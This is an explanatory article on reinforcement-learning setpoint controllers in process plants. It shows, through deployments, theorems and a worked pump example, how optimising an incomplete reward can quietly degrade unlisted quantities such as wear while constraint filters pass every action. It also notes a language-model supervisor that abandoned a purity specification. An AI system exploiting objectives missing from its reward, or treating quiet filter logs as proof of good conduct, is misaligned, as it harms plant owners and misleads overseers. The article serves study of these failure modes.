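# Can constraint filters catch objectives missing from a process controller's reward?

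## Learned setpoint controllers and the filters around them

Process control keeps a running plant, such as a refinery, a chemical works or a heating system, at the right temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. Automatic loops handle most of this, each holding one quantity at a target value called the setpoint. Operators, fixed rules or conventional optimisation software have traditionally chosen the setpoints. Over the past several years, a few plants have used reinforcement learning for some of these decisions. In this kind of machine learning, a program improves a decision rule by trying actions and scoring the results. The rule, called the policy, maps plant measurements to setpoints, and the score is called the reward.

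A reward covers only what its designers put into it, so engineers add a list of limits. They often also add a constraint filter, which is software between the policy and the plant that changes or blocks actions predicted to break a listed limit. Omitted objectives are those in neither the reward nor the list, such as pump wear, emissions, product quality or the load on the next unit downstream. They can get worse while the controller earns a high reward and stays within every limit. It is not obvious whether a filter, or a monitor added beside it, can catch this.

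### How a plant is controlled in layers

The lowest layer consists of regulatory loops. A typical loop measures a temperature, compares it with the setpoint and moves a valve to reduce the difference. The usual algorithm is PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which computes the correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

A supervisory layer above the loops picks the setpoints, usually over minutes or hours, to save energy or raise output. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, consider this layer the natural place for reinforcement learning in well-understood plants, because proven loops below it maintain stability while the policy optimizes economic performance. Many plants already run model predictive control in this layer, using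 an explicit model of the process to plan several moves ahead within stated limits. Industry often calls this "advanced process control", or APC. Both layers typically run on the plant's networked control computers, the distributed control system or DCS.

Protection is separate from setpoint control and works the same way whether a person, a rule or a neural network chose the setpoints. Alarms alert an operator when a measurement crosses a threshold. Interlocks prevent particular combinations, such as running a pump against a closed inlet valve. An emergency shutdown system, normally with its own sensors and logic, brings the equipment to a safe state when a critical measurement goes too far outside its normal range.

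### Reinforcement learning on a heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller on a real heating network at the ETA Research Factory, a test plant in Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler makes only heat, and a storage tank stores or releases heat on command. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat producers and the consumers. The network has to supply heat at 70 °C when the factory is producing and at 55 °C when it is only heating the building.

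The policy receives three temperatures from each tank, the total heat demand, the on/off state of the machines, the running time of the heat and power units, the factory's operating mode and electricity demand, and current energy prices. Every 180 seconds it picks one of three options for each of four devices, which gives 81 possible actions. The boiler and the two heat and power units can each be off or run at one of two setpoints, and the storage tank can discharge, idle or charge. Local controllers still sequence the pumps and valves and regulate the temperatures.

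The reward is a weighted sum of costs. Electricity, gas and maintenance enter in money. Temperature deviations, switch-ons, runs shorter than the permitted minimum and a premature end to a training episode have no market price, so the designers chose weights for them, using the old rule-based controller as a reference. Training then searches for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward,

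$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\right],\qquad r_k=r(x_k,u_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$, $u_k$ the action, $r$ the reward and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. This is the standard objective in reinforcement learning, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set it out. A quantity that does not appear in $r$ has no influence on which policy wins, except through its correlation with something that does.

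A learner that starts by trying actions more or less at random cannot train on a working plant, so the Darmstadt engineers trained theirs in a simulator built from physical equations and calibrated on plant data. Over a two-day check, the simulated totals came within 6% of the measured ones for electricity and 5% for gas. The alternative is offline reinforcement learning, which trains only on a fixed record of past measurements and actions. Bloor and colleagues cite a controller for flatness in steel rolling that learned this way from factory data. The weakness of this method is that the learner has to guess the value of actions that are rare or missing in the record, and training steers the policy towards the guesses that are too optimistic.

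Training in a simulator can cause a similar problem. Over 90 simulated days, the learned controller in Darmstadt had lower operating costs than the rule-based one, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. Over three days on the real network, its costs were higher, at 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its average shortfall below the target temperature was 3.5 kelvin against 1.1. The real trial was short and the two controllers started from different tank temperatures, but the direction of the result is clear enough.

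### Where the constraint filter sits

The formula above does not prevent a policy from breaking a limit. Engineers write a limit as an inequality, $g(x_k,u_k)\le 0$; for the buffer tank, $g$ could be the temperature minus 85 °C. A listed constraint is an inequality that the controller or filter can check. Schoellig and colleagues describe a constraint filter, which they call a safety filter, as working independently of the policy. It receives the proposed action, passes it through if the limits will hold, and otherwise makes a small correction. A closely related device, the shield, overrides the policy with a backup. Both have to look ahead, because a plant can be within all its limits even when no action can keep it there.

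The Darmstadt network has a simple filter, a mask that removes actions before they reach the plant if they would end a heat and power unit's run in under three hours. It also has a fallback controller, which takes over when the policy is switched off or overridden. The fallback acts after the buffer temperature has left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C in production mode). The plant's control system then restores the incumbent controller, the rules that ran the plant before the policy, until the temperature has recovered. Other plants may fall back on a simpler controller or an operator.

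Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, that has the full stack of safeguards. Rule-based limits constrain the policy, the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stay active, and operators can stop the policy and return to conventional control. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, which runs the plant.

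That is sound practice, but adding layers does not necessarily widen coverage. The filter, alarms, interlocks and shutdown system all compare a measured or predicted quantity with a limit that an engineer chose. Only the operator can react to something for which no one set a limit, and only if it is visible on a screen or in the field.

### Broken limits, weak weights and missing objectives

A learned controller can disappoint its owners in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

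A learned setpoint controller can break a limit even when its reward penalises doing so. *Real-time Optimization of Industrial Processes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Stolte and colleagues, describes this happening in a simulated Shell reactor system. Their policy set 52 variables to maximise production of one valuable hydrocarbon, subject to bounds on those variables and on 228 outputs, a cap on total feed and a condition on pressures. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for every violation, but some policies still broke limits and scored well because the reward for extra production outweighed the penalty. The team then added a step that acted as a filter, rejecting any solution outside the limits.

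A reward can also give a listed objective too little weight. In the Darmstadt simulation, the average run of the heat and power units fell from 15.6 hours under the old rules to 4.4 hours under the learned policy. Shorter runs mean more starts and more wear. But 4.4 hours is above the manufacturer's three-hour minimum, so a filter would have had nothing to block. The reward already included a term for switch-ons, and the total reward improved. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what a start costs the owner. Lademann and colleagues do not treat it as one, and on the real network the difference nearly vanished (10.8 hours against 11.2). Anyone who wants longer runs can raise the weight of the switch-on term.

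The remaining case, and the main subject from here on, is the omitted objective. Neither $r$ nor any $g$ contains it, so there is no weight to raise and no limit to tighten. Carbon dioxide is a harmless example from Darmstadt. The engineers judge a controller partly by its emissions but did not include them in the reward. Emissions still fell, from 266 to 242 grams per kilowatt-hour in simulation and from 280 to 276 on the real network, presumably because burning less gas cuts both costs and emissions. Omission does damage when increasing the reward makes the missing quantity worse. The engineers would have noticed a rise in emissions because they were measuring them.

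The Shell reactor model takes the catalyst activity in each reactor as a given input and computes a steady state, so no choice of setpoints can age the catalyst. In many real reactors, running hotter ages it. A policy trained on this model could therefore learn to push temperatures to their upper bounds with no apparent penalty. This is an inference from how the model is built, and the study was done only in simulation.

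Sometimes a reward omits the needs of a neighbouring unit. At the Big West refinery in Utah, according to the trade magazine PTQ (2025), a learned controller runs a debutaniser, a column that splits a stream into a gasoline component and lighter olefins. The gasoline is worth more, so making less olefin is more profitable, but only down to the amount that fills the alkylation unit downstream. If the engineers had left that condition out of the reward, training would have favoured underfeeding the alkylation unit, even with the column within all its own limits.

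These failures overlap somewhat. A penalty turns a limit into one more weighted term, as the Shell team found, and giving a term zero weight is mathematically the same as omitting it. In practice, though, a badly weighted term, unlike an omitted one, still appears in a document where a reviewer can question it.

### Where learned controllers run today

The Yokkaichi column, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber, has the longest public record. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. A learned policy was trained in a simulator, and for six months operators reviewed its suggestions and entered them by hand. It then ran the valves alone for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the policy, announced its formal adoption the following year (Yokogawa,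 2023). Sakura reported in 2026 that the policy had been in routine use for more than four years and used about 40% less steam than manual control. The policy moves the valves itself, so this is not strictly setpoint control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall operators telephoning during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of.

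Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several learned controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It reported early reductions of 10 to 15% in the use of both steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% in electricity use. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

Refining is the other centre of activity, mainly through the American vendor Imubit, which supplied the Big West controller. Its method falls between simulator training and offline learning, because engineers fit a neural network to the plant's recorded history and train the policy inside that network. The debutaniser gained 2% in throughput. It is less clear how widely the method is used. In 2025, PTQ reported more than 90 refining applications. Imubit's *Customers and results* claims over 100 closed-loop controllers across all industries, working inside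 an operating envelope, the region of conditions that plant engineers have declared acceptable. An Imubit slide deck (2026) claims more than 250 deployed applications, though an "application" may be something looser than a closed-loop controller. The same deck describes the product as the only commercial one of its kind in production, which is hard to reconcile with Yokkaichi.

Some AI systems in control rooms only advise operators. In November 2026 Evonik described models at its Marl and Antwerp sites that recommend efficient operating points for separating 1-butene. Operators see the recommendations on a dashboard and make the decisions. Evonik does not present the system as reinforcement learning.

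Nearly all of this evidence comes from vendors or from customers speaking on vendors' platforms, which is a reason to treat the percentages with some care. The choice of which quantities to report matters more here. Steam, amine, electricity and throughput are the quantities these projects set out to improve. The published Yokkaichi results cover level, product quality, steam and related emissions, but not valve wear. Good results on the listed objectives don't show whether the omitted ones got better or worse.

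Research in this area is still mostly done in simulation. Lademann and colleagues report this for industrial energy systems. The six earlier applications they review, in industry and in buildings, all stayed in simulation, and the two real deployments on industrial energy systems that they name were both at the Darmstadt test plant. Bloor and colleagues find a "persistent gap" between simulation studies and industrial use across process engineering. This is partly because data is scarce. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), which tests its method on a simulated polymerisation reactor, notes that chemical plants can rarely supply enough experimental data for training, and that detailed models are often too slow to make up for the shortage. Researchers therefore often compare methods on shared simulated plants, such as those in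 *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024). A simulated plant can reveal harm to an objective missing from the reward only if someone programmed it to compute the relevant quantity.

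## What a constraint filter guarantees

The mask on the Darmstadt heating network enforces its minimum run time without a forecast. Most limits in a process plant require a forecast, which a predictive safety filter calculates from a model of the plant. This kind of filter also comes with a mathematical proof, so it is a good case for judging what a constraint filter can do about an omitted objective.

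### How a predictive safety filter works

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set out the basic design. At each control step the policy proposes an action. The filter takes the current measurements and a model of the plant, and searches for a backup plan: a sequence of $N$ actions that respects every listed constraint and ends in the terminal safe set. This set is a region where a simple, trusted controller can hold the plant indefinitely, such as the neighbourhood of a stable steady state. Among all the plans that qualify, the filter picks the one whose opening action is closest to the policy's proposal. In the notation of the previous section, it solves

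$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\ \lVert v_0-\pi(x_k)\rVert$$

subject to

$$\hat x_0=x_k,\qquad \hat x_{i+1}=f(\hat x_i,v_i),\qquad g(\hat x_i,v_i)\le 0\ \text{ for } i=0,\dots,N-1,\qquad \hat x_N\in S$$

where $\pi(x_k)$ is the policy's proposal, $v_i$ are the planned actions, $\hat x_i$ the states that the model $f$ predicts, $g$ the listed constraints and $S$ the terminal safe set. Only $v_0$ reaches the plant. If the proposal has a backup plan behind it, the minimum distance is zero and the filter passes it unchanged. If it has none, the plant receives the nearest action that does. One step later the filter takes new measurements and solves the problem again.

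Suppose a tank is 80% full, with a listed limit of 90% and an inlet flow that takes five minutes to ramp down to zero. The policy outputs a fill rate of 5% a minute for the next minute. That would bring the level to 85%, and the ramp-down would add another 12.5%, for a total of 97.5%, so no backup plan could keep the level within the limit. The filter cuts the rate to about 2.86% a minute, the highest rate that keeps the level from passing 90% by the end of the ramp-down.

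If the search fails at a step after succeeding at the previous one, the filter still has the rest of the previous plan, which is one step shorter and still ends in the terminal safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm solves the problem again over this shorter horizon. If the full search fails for $N$ steps in a row, the plant will have reached the terminal safe set, and the simple controller takes over. With an exact model, one successful plan at the start is enough to keep the plant within its limits from then on.

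*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three other filters that use the same components in different ways. Backup control barrier functions adjust the proposed action, much as above. Model predictive shielding either uses the proposed action or switches to the backup policy. Gatekeeper calculates how long the learned policy can run before the backup has to take over. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the over-caution in such filters to judging safety by whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, rather than by what the policy would do next. If the backup is a slow shutdown, the filter may block an action that the policy would have reversed by itself a minute later.

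The smallest change to an action is also not always the best one. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that choosing it ignores long-run reward, so a policy trained without the filter can perform poorly once the filter is applied. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) adds that correcting only the next action can produce short-sighted, overly conservative or oscillating behaviour.

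### The conditions behind the guarantee

No plant model is exact, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits inside the plan. Later steps have to stay further inside them, because prediction errors add up. With the settings they use for a simulated pendulum, the tenth step of a plan has to keep within about 80% of each limit. They prove that for any such margin there is a model error small enough that, if a plan exists at the start,

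$$\Pr\big(g(x_k,u_k)\le 0\ \text{ for all } k\big)\ \ge\ p$$

where $p$ is the probability with which the bound on the model error holds. In their test, a simple learner swung the pendulum upright after eight attempts without breaking its position limits. The same learner broke them when it ran without the filter.

The bound on the model error has to hold for as long as the filter runs, but heat exchangers foul and catalysts age. A model that was accurate at commissioning can be wrong two years later, and the filter will still certify plans that the real plant can't follow.

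The filter also needs the true state of the plant, since every plan starts from $x_k$. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that the measurements must be fresh and that the calculation must finish before the action is due. They also warn about shared faults. If the policy and the filter read the same drifting level sensor, both receive the wrong level, and the filter adds little protection.

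Some filters give up the proof to gain speed or to avoid needing a model. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a filter by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for breaking a constraint and rewarding it for barely changing the proposed action. Zhang and colleagues also learn their filter from data. It kept a simulated humanoid robot safe in 99.95% of cases in one task while retaining 97% of the unfiltered reward, but they state that the learned filter only approximates the ideal one and that their optimality result does not apply to it.

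The remaining condition is that the limits are the right ones, which no proof about the filter can establish because the theorem takes $g$ as given. Gao and colleagues write that each way of writing down a safety requirement "defines the scope of its guarantees". Their example is a deliberate attack, in which a robot obeys all its force and speed limits but carries a cup to a place that the attacker chose. An omitted objective can cause the same kind of failure without an attacker. Suppose two setpoints both satisfy $g$, but one wears out a pump ten times as fast as the other. The filter passes whichever the policy proposes, because wear appears neither in the constraints nor in the distance that the filter minimises.

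### Why a flaw in the reward survives filtering

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not reduce performance. Engineers have long suspected that filters do, since a policy that keeps triggering the filter may never learn to do its job well.

Oh and colleagues start from the safe set, the largest set of states in which the plant can stay within its limits forever. For any state $x$ in this set, let $A(x)$ be the actions that are certain to keep the plant inside it. A perfect filter $\phi$ passes every action in $A(x)$ unchanged and replaces every other action with one from $A(x)$. Such a filter is "sufficiently permissive" in the strict sense that it never blocks an action unnecessarily. They assume that this filter exists, that every training run starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and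 that neither the reward nor the plant's behaviour changes over time.

Under these assumptions, training through the filter never breaks a limit, and the usual convergence results for learning algorithms still hold. A policy that is optimal under the filter also earns as much reward as the best policy among all those that never break a limit. The proof compares the equations that define the best achievable reward $V$ in the two settings. Behind the filter, the learner picks the proposal $a$ with the highest value of $r(x,\phi(x,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]$, where $x'$ is the next state. As $a$ runs over all possible proposals, $\phi(x,a)$ runs over exactly the safe actions, so

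$$\max_{a}\big\{r(x,\phi(x,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}=\max_{a\in A(x)}\big\{r(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}$$

The two sides define the same equation, so they have the same solution. In simulated driving tasks, a filter that projected each proposed action forward until the vehicle could stop allowed no violations during training, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of the comparison methods. A learned approximation of the filter allowed some violations, but fewer than the comparison methods did.

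The same $r$ stands on both sides of that equation, and the proof works for any bounded reward, including a bad one. Suppose the owner's true value is $r-c$, where $c$ is the cost of something that nobody wrote down. Let $\pi_r$ be the best safe policy by the written reward and $\pi_*$ the best safe policy by the true value. Writing $J_c$ for the expected total of the omitted cost, the owner's loss from running $\pi_r$ satisfies

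$$J_{r-c}(\pi_*)-J_{r-c}(\pi_r)\ \le\ J_c(\pi_r)-J_c(\pi_*)$$

because $\pi_r$ earns at least as much written reward as $\pi_*$. The loss can thus come close to the whole of the extra omitted cost, and nothing in the definition of a perfect filter keeps that extra cost small.

This affects the advice Oh and colleagues draw from their theorem, which is to train and deploy with the most permissive filter available. The advice is sound if the reward is complete. If the reward omits an objective, a more permissive filter gives the policy more room to raise $r$ at the expense of $c$, and better training brings the plant closer to $\pi_r$. Some omitted objectives also undermine the theorem's assumptions. For example, a plant that fouls or wears under its controller changes its behaviour over time, unless the state includes the fouling or wear.

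### How far an unmentioned quantity can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what value a quantity omitted from the reward reaches if optimisation continues. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, each scaled so that more is better. For a plant these might be output, machine condition and clean air. The reward covers only $J$ of them, with $J<L$. They represent finite resources as a constraint $C(s)\le 0$ on the attribute vector $s$, and each attribute $s_k$ has a lowest possible value $b_k$.

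Their Theorem 1 is that if the optimisation settles at some state $s^*$, then every attribute $k$ missing from the reward ends at its minimum, $s^*_k=b_k$. If a missing attribute such as machine condition settled above its minimum, letting it decline slightly would free resources, and using them to increase output would raise the reward. That state would not have the highest reward, so the optimisation could not have settled there.

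This argument depends on several assumptions. The constraint $C$ must be continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so that reducing any attribute always allows an increase in another. The reward must be continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute it includes, and the true utility must be continuous and strictly increasing in all $L$ attributes. The optimiser must reach the highest reward available, and the state must converge. Even then, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", because an attribute's minimum may be harmless. Their Theorem 2 covers the harmful case. Roughly, if moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute can fall low enough, then optimising the incomplete reward eventually takes true utility below any given level. In their example of a system that recommends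 online content, true utility rises before it falls, so an early improvement is weak evidence about the end state.

Real plants break these assumptions in several ways, often to the owner's benefit. Omitted quantities don't always compete with the reward. In Darmstadt, burning less gas cut both costs and emissions. Some rewards stop increasing at a target, as with the Big West debutaniser, where extra olefin loses money once the alkylation unit is full. Training often stops well short of the optimum, and the Darmstadt policy did worse than the old rules on the real network. Equipment also has physical limits, and once output can't rise any further, letting a machine deteriorate adds nothing to the reward.

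So the theorem is a poor forecast for any particular plant, but it is more useful for predicting the direction in which an omitted quantity will move. When that quantity trades off against the reward, better optimisation reduces it until something else, possibly a listed constraint, prevents further reduction.

### A plant with one setpoint

For example, an invented plant has a single setpoint, the flow $u$ through a pump, which can range from 0 to 10. The written reward is $u$, because the plant sells what it pumps. The true value is $u-0.1u^2$, where the second term is pump wear, which the reward omits. The only listed constraint is $u\le 8$, which engineers chose to keep the pressure in a pipe within the pipe's rating.

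| Controller | Flow $u$ | Written reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no filter | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Learned policy with filter | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Incumbent controller | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| True optimum | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

Without a filter, the policy runs the pump at its maximum flow of 10, and wear cancels the entire reward, leaving a true value of zero. This is an instance of Theorem 1, with pump condition at its minimum. The filter replaces 10 with the nearest permitted flow, 8, which raises the true value to 1.6. But replacing the incumbent controller with the filtered policy doubles the written reward from 4 to 8 and cuts the true value by a third, even though the filtered policy stays within every limit.

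The filter helps here only because the pipe limit happens to cap the same variable that causes the wear. The pipe's pressure rating determines the limit and has nothing to do with the pump, yet the filter's benefit depends on where the limit falls. A limit of 10 gives no protection. At 6, the filtered policy has a true value of 2.4, the same as the incumbent. At 5 the policy is optimal, but at 2 the limit is so tight that the true value falls back to 1.6. An over-cautious filter that held the flow at 7 would achieve a true value of 2.1, so the conservatism that Kim and colleagues criticise adds 0.5 in this plant. Engineers who made the filter more accurate would unknowingly lose that benefit.

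If a second pump has the same reward and hidden wear as the first but no listed constraint, the policy runs it at 10, for a true value of 0. The filter passes every proposal for that pump because the pipe limit applies only to the first.

A limit can also shift harm elsewhere. Suppose instead that two pumps share a total flow of at most 10. The first earns 1 per unit of flow and does not wear. The second, with flow $w$, earns 0.9 per unit, but its wear lowers the true value by $w^2$, which the written reward omits. With no filter, the policy sends all the flow through the first pump, and the true value is 10. If a filter caps the first pump at 8, the policy sends the remaining 2 through the second. The written reward is then 9.8, but wear reduces the true value to 5.8. Leaving the second pump off would have given 8. The cap may be necessary for safety, but the policy responds to it by causing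 wear that did not occur without the filter.

Limits that give this kind of accidental protection are probably common in real plants. The three-hour minimum run in Darmstadt restricts each heat and power unit to eight starts a day, and would have done so even if the designers had left starts out of the reward. The protection is loose, because the old rules led to only about one and a half starts a day in simulation. Upper bounds on reactor temperature also limit how fast a policy can age a catalyst, even if they were set for another reason.

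This kind of protection is fragile because nobody has recorded it as protection. Engineers who fit a stronger pipe and raise the limit from 8 to 10 will check the pipe, the flanges and the relief valve, but they have no reason to check the pump. An assessor who wants to count a limit as protection for an omitted objective should be able to name the variable the two share and the value at which the harm becomes unacceptable. Once the assessor can do that, the objective is no longer really omitted and should have its own limit or reward term.

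### Were filters ever meant to do this?

Control engineers can reasonably reply that a constraint filter was never meant to repair a reward. Wabersich and Zeilinger write that their filter "only has the task of keeping the system safe" and need not control it well by any other measure, such as comfort. They present this as an advantage, because keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it optimally. One filter can also serve many policies. A filter that evaluated overall value would need a complete statement of what the owner wants, and anyone with such a statement could put it in the reward.

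The reply is correct about what filters are for. An experiment on a simulated distillation column shows how the division of labour works when the objective is flawed. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model, rather than a reinforcement-learning policy, choose purity setpoints every five minutes. A gate copied the simulated plant, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed setpoints and checked nine constraints, including product purity. If any failed, the gate kept the last setpoints it had accepted.

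At some operating points the language model abandoned the purity specification. The gate reduced the accumulated purity error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.77, against roughly 0.38 for a conventional predictive controller. The fault remained, however, and the plant ran with a steady offset. Rosenthal describes the gate's effect as containment without recovery. The gate could contain the error only because purity was one of the nine constraints. A one-line change to the model's instructions eliminated the behaviour, which had occurred in six runs in ten. In a larger test, the gate also made one otherwise well-behaved operating point unusable because the purity specification sat exactly on a limit, which caused 534 of the gate's 590 interventions.

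An obvious remedy is to add the missing quantity to the filter's constraints. This works in the one-pump plant, where the constraint $0.1u^2\le 2.5$ makes the filter reduce the flow to 5. The filter's mathematics poses no obstacle once someone has identified the wear, can predict it and has chosen a sensible limit.

Damage that accumulates is harder to list as a constraint. A predictive filter needs a terminal safe set, a set of states in which the plant can stay within its limits forever. If total wear is a constrained state and the pump wears whenever it runs, the plant can do that only when switched off. Engineers can get around this by limiting the rate of wear or by setting a wear budget that resets at each overhaul. Either way, they have to decide how much wear to accept for a given output, a judgement that belongs in the reward.

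The reply is weakest where the filter itself adds to the harm. Oh and colleagues note earlier findings that a policy unaware of its filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and trigger repeated overrides, making the system chatter. In a plant, chatter would move valves back and forth, and valve wear is a typical omitted objective. The filter minimises the distance between the proposed and corrected setpoints, which doesn't account for the wear from moving a valve. The humanoid robot that Zhang and colleagues trained also puts its constraint first. After a hard push, it gives up its balance and falls away from a nearby person, because the constraint covers the person but not the robot's balance. That is the right choice for the robot, but it also shows how much else can be lost when a filter enforces its constraints.

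Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two alternatives. The first is to make the optimiser hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a gain in true utility. In the one-pump plant, this would keep the flow at the incumbent's 4, since any change in flow changes the wear. The second is for people to revise the reward as conditions change, with the optimiser moving slowly enough for them to react. The need for time to react is one argument for limiting how fast setpoints move. Someone who raised the flow from 4 in small steps and compared the extra output with the extra wear would stop at 5. The first proposal needs a way to hold wear steady and the second needs someone to measure it, so neither helps with a quantity that nobody has thought of.

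If an assessor accepts the reply that a filter is not meant to deal with gaps in the reward, they cannot treat the filter's presence, or a log showing few or no interventions, as evidence that the reward is complete. In the one-pump plant, a policy trained behind the filter can learn to propose a flow of exactly 8. The filter would then have nothing to correct, and its log would stay empty while the plant earned a third less than it did under the incumbent controller.

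## Controllers that exploited wear, emissions, quality or downstream units

The one-pump plant is imaginary, but researchers have seen similar behaviour in simulated wastewater works and a simulated heating network. Some rewards left out the quantity that got worse, while others included it but gave it too little weight. Some of the controllers used conventional optimisers rather than learned policies. Whether a constraint filter would have helped depends on these details.

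### Oxygen setpoints that swung between extremes

In an activated sludge plant, bacteria in tanks of wastewater consume the pollutants. Blowers supply air to some of the tanks, because the bacteria that turn ammonium into nitrate need oxygen. The mixture then flows to a clarifier, a settling tank where the bacteria sink as sludge and the cleaned water runs off as effluent. Pumps return most of the sludge to the tanks and remove the surplus for disposal.

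Croll, Ikuma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, trained policies on Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1, a standard simulated wastewater plant. ("WRRF" stands for water resource recovery facility, a newer name for a wastewater plant.) They based the reward on the benchmark's cost function, which includes energy for aeration, mixing and pumping, the disposal of sludge, and a charge for the mass of pollutants discharged, but not equipment wear. The benchmark also sets limits on the effluent.

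In Croll and colleagues' first experiment, four learning algorithms each trained a policy to choose the dissolved-oxygen setpoint for the last three of the plant's five zones. Only two of them, A2C and TD3, produced policies that met the effluent limits. The TD3 policy behaved much like ammonia-based aeration control, the conventional method of setting the oxygen level according to ammonium, and it cut costs by 1.8%. The A2C policy tended to alternate between very low and very high oxygen setpoints. The researchers judged it impractical for a physical plant because the swings would wear out equipment.

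Wear was entirely missing from the objectives here. Both policies met every written limit, and a plot of the setpoints revealed the A2C policy's swings between extremes. A filter that enforced the effluent limits would have allowed those swings. So would upper and lower bounds on the setpoint, assuming that both extremes were permitted values.

It is less clear whether the swings earned any reward. The TD3 policy saved money without them, so the A2C policy may simply have been a poor solution that the reward did not penalize. The swings would wear out the blowers in either case. Better training may remove them if they earn nothing, but will reinforce them if they raise the reward.

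### Why learned policies favour extreme actions

Control engineers use the term "bang-bang" for a controller that uses only the two ends of its range. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why learned policies so often end up this way. They consider a system whose rate of change depends linearly on the action $u$, where $u$ lies between −1 and 1. The controller earns a reward that depends on the state and pays a cost $c(u)$ for acting. A standard result in optimal control, Pontryagin's maximum principle, then reduces the choice at each moment to

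$$\max_{-1\le u\le 1}\ \big\{q\,u-c(u)\big\}$$

where $q$ is the future reward gained per unit of action at that moment.

If the reward leaves out the cost of acting, $c(u)$ is zero and the expression is a straight line in $u$, which is highest at one end. The best action is 1 when $q$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so if $q$ drifts from 0.1 to −0.1, the best action jumps from 1 to −1. With a cost of $u^2$, the best action is $q/2$, so the same drift moves it only from 0.05 to −0.05. With a cost of $|u|$, the best action is zero at both values of $q$, and the controller uses only −1, 0 and 1.

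Omitting wear can therefore remove the only term that would have kept the policy away from extreme settings. Charging for electricity in proportion to use does not fully replace it, because the charge acts like the $|u|$ penalty and mainly adds an "off" position. Aeration favours extreme settings somewhat less than this model does, because the air needed rises ever more steeply as the water approaches oxygen saturation. This may be why the TD3 policy settled on middle settings.

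Seyde and colleagues tested the idea on simulated robots with four learning algorithms. They replaced each policy's bell curve over all possible actions with a weighted random choice between the minimum and maximum actions. The restricted policies generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones, which had also drifted towards the extremes on several tasks although nothing forced them to. The restricted policies did worse on tasks that penalized effort. In one such task, a restricted policy swung a pole upright but kept incurring penalties because it used full-strength pushes to hold it there.

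Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robots coped partly because their own mass smoothed out the abrupt inputs. A wastewater tank does the same on a larger scale. Water typically spends most of a day or longer in the plant, so brief swings in oxygen largely average out before the effluent leaves. The blowers and valves still go through every swing, so an effluent limit is a poor way to detect this kind of wear.

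The problem also occurs on real machines. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a quadrotor drone and found that smoothing the policy cut power consumption by almost 80%. According to *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), learned building controllers still often switch back and forth rapidly, which shortens the life of valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment for little gain.

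### Penalties and rate limits for movement

The usual remedy is to add a movement penalty to the reward. In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) compared penalties on the first, second and third differences of the action over time, and called the third jerk. In a simulated two-zone building, their smooth controller reduced equipment switching by 60%, with what they describe as a modest loss of performance. On two of their four simulated robot tasks, however, the jerk penalty lowered the average reward by about 30%, although results varied widely between runs. On the other two, the average reward was slightly higher.

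Seyde and colleagues also found that ordinary policies learned to do almost nothing when rewards were rare and actions were penalized, because staying still avoided the penalty and the policies never encountered the reward.

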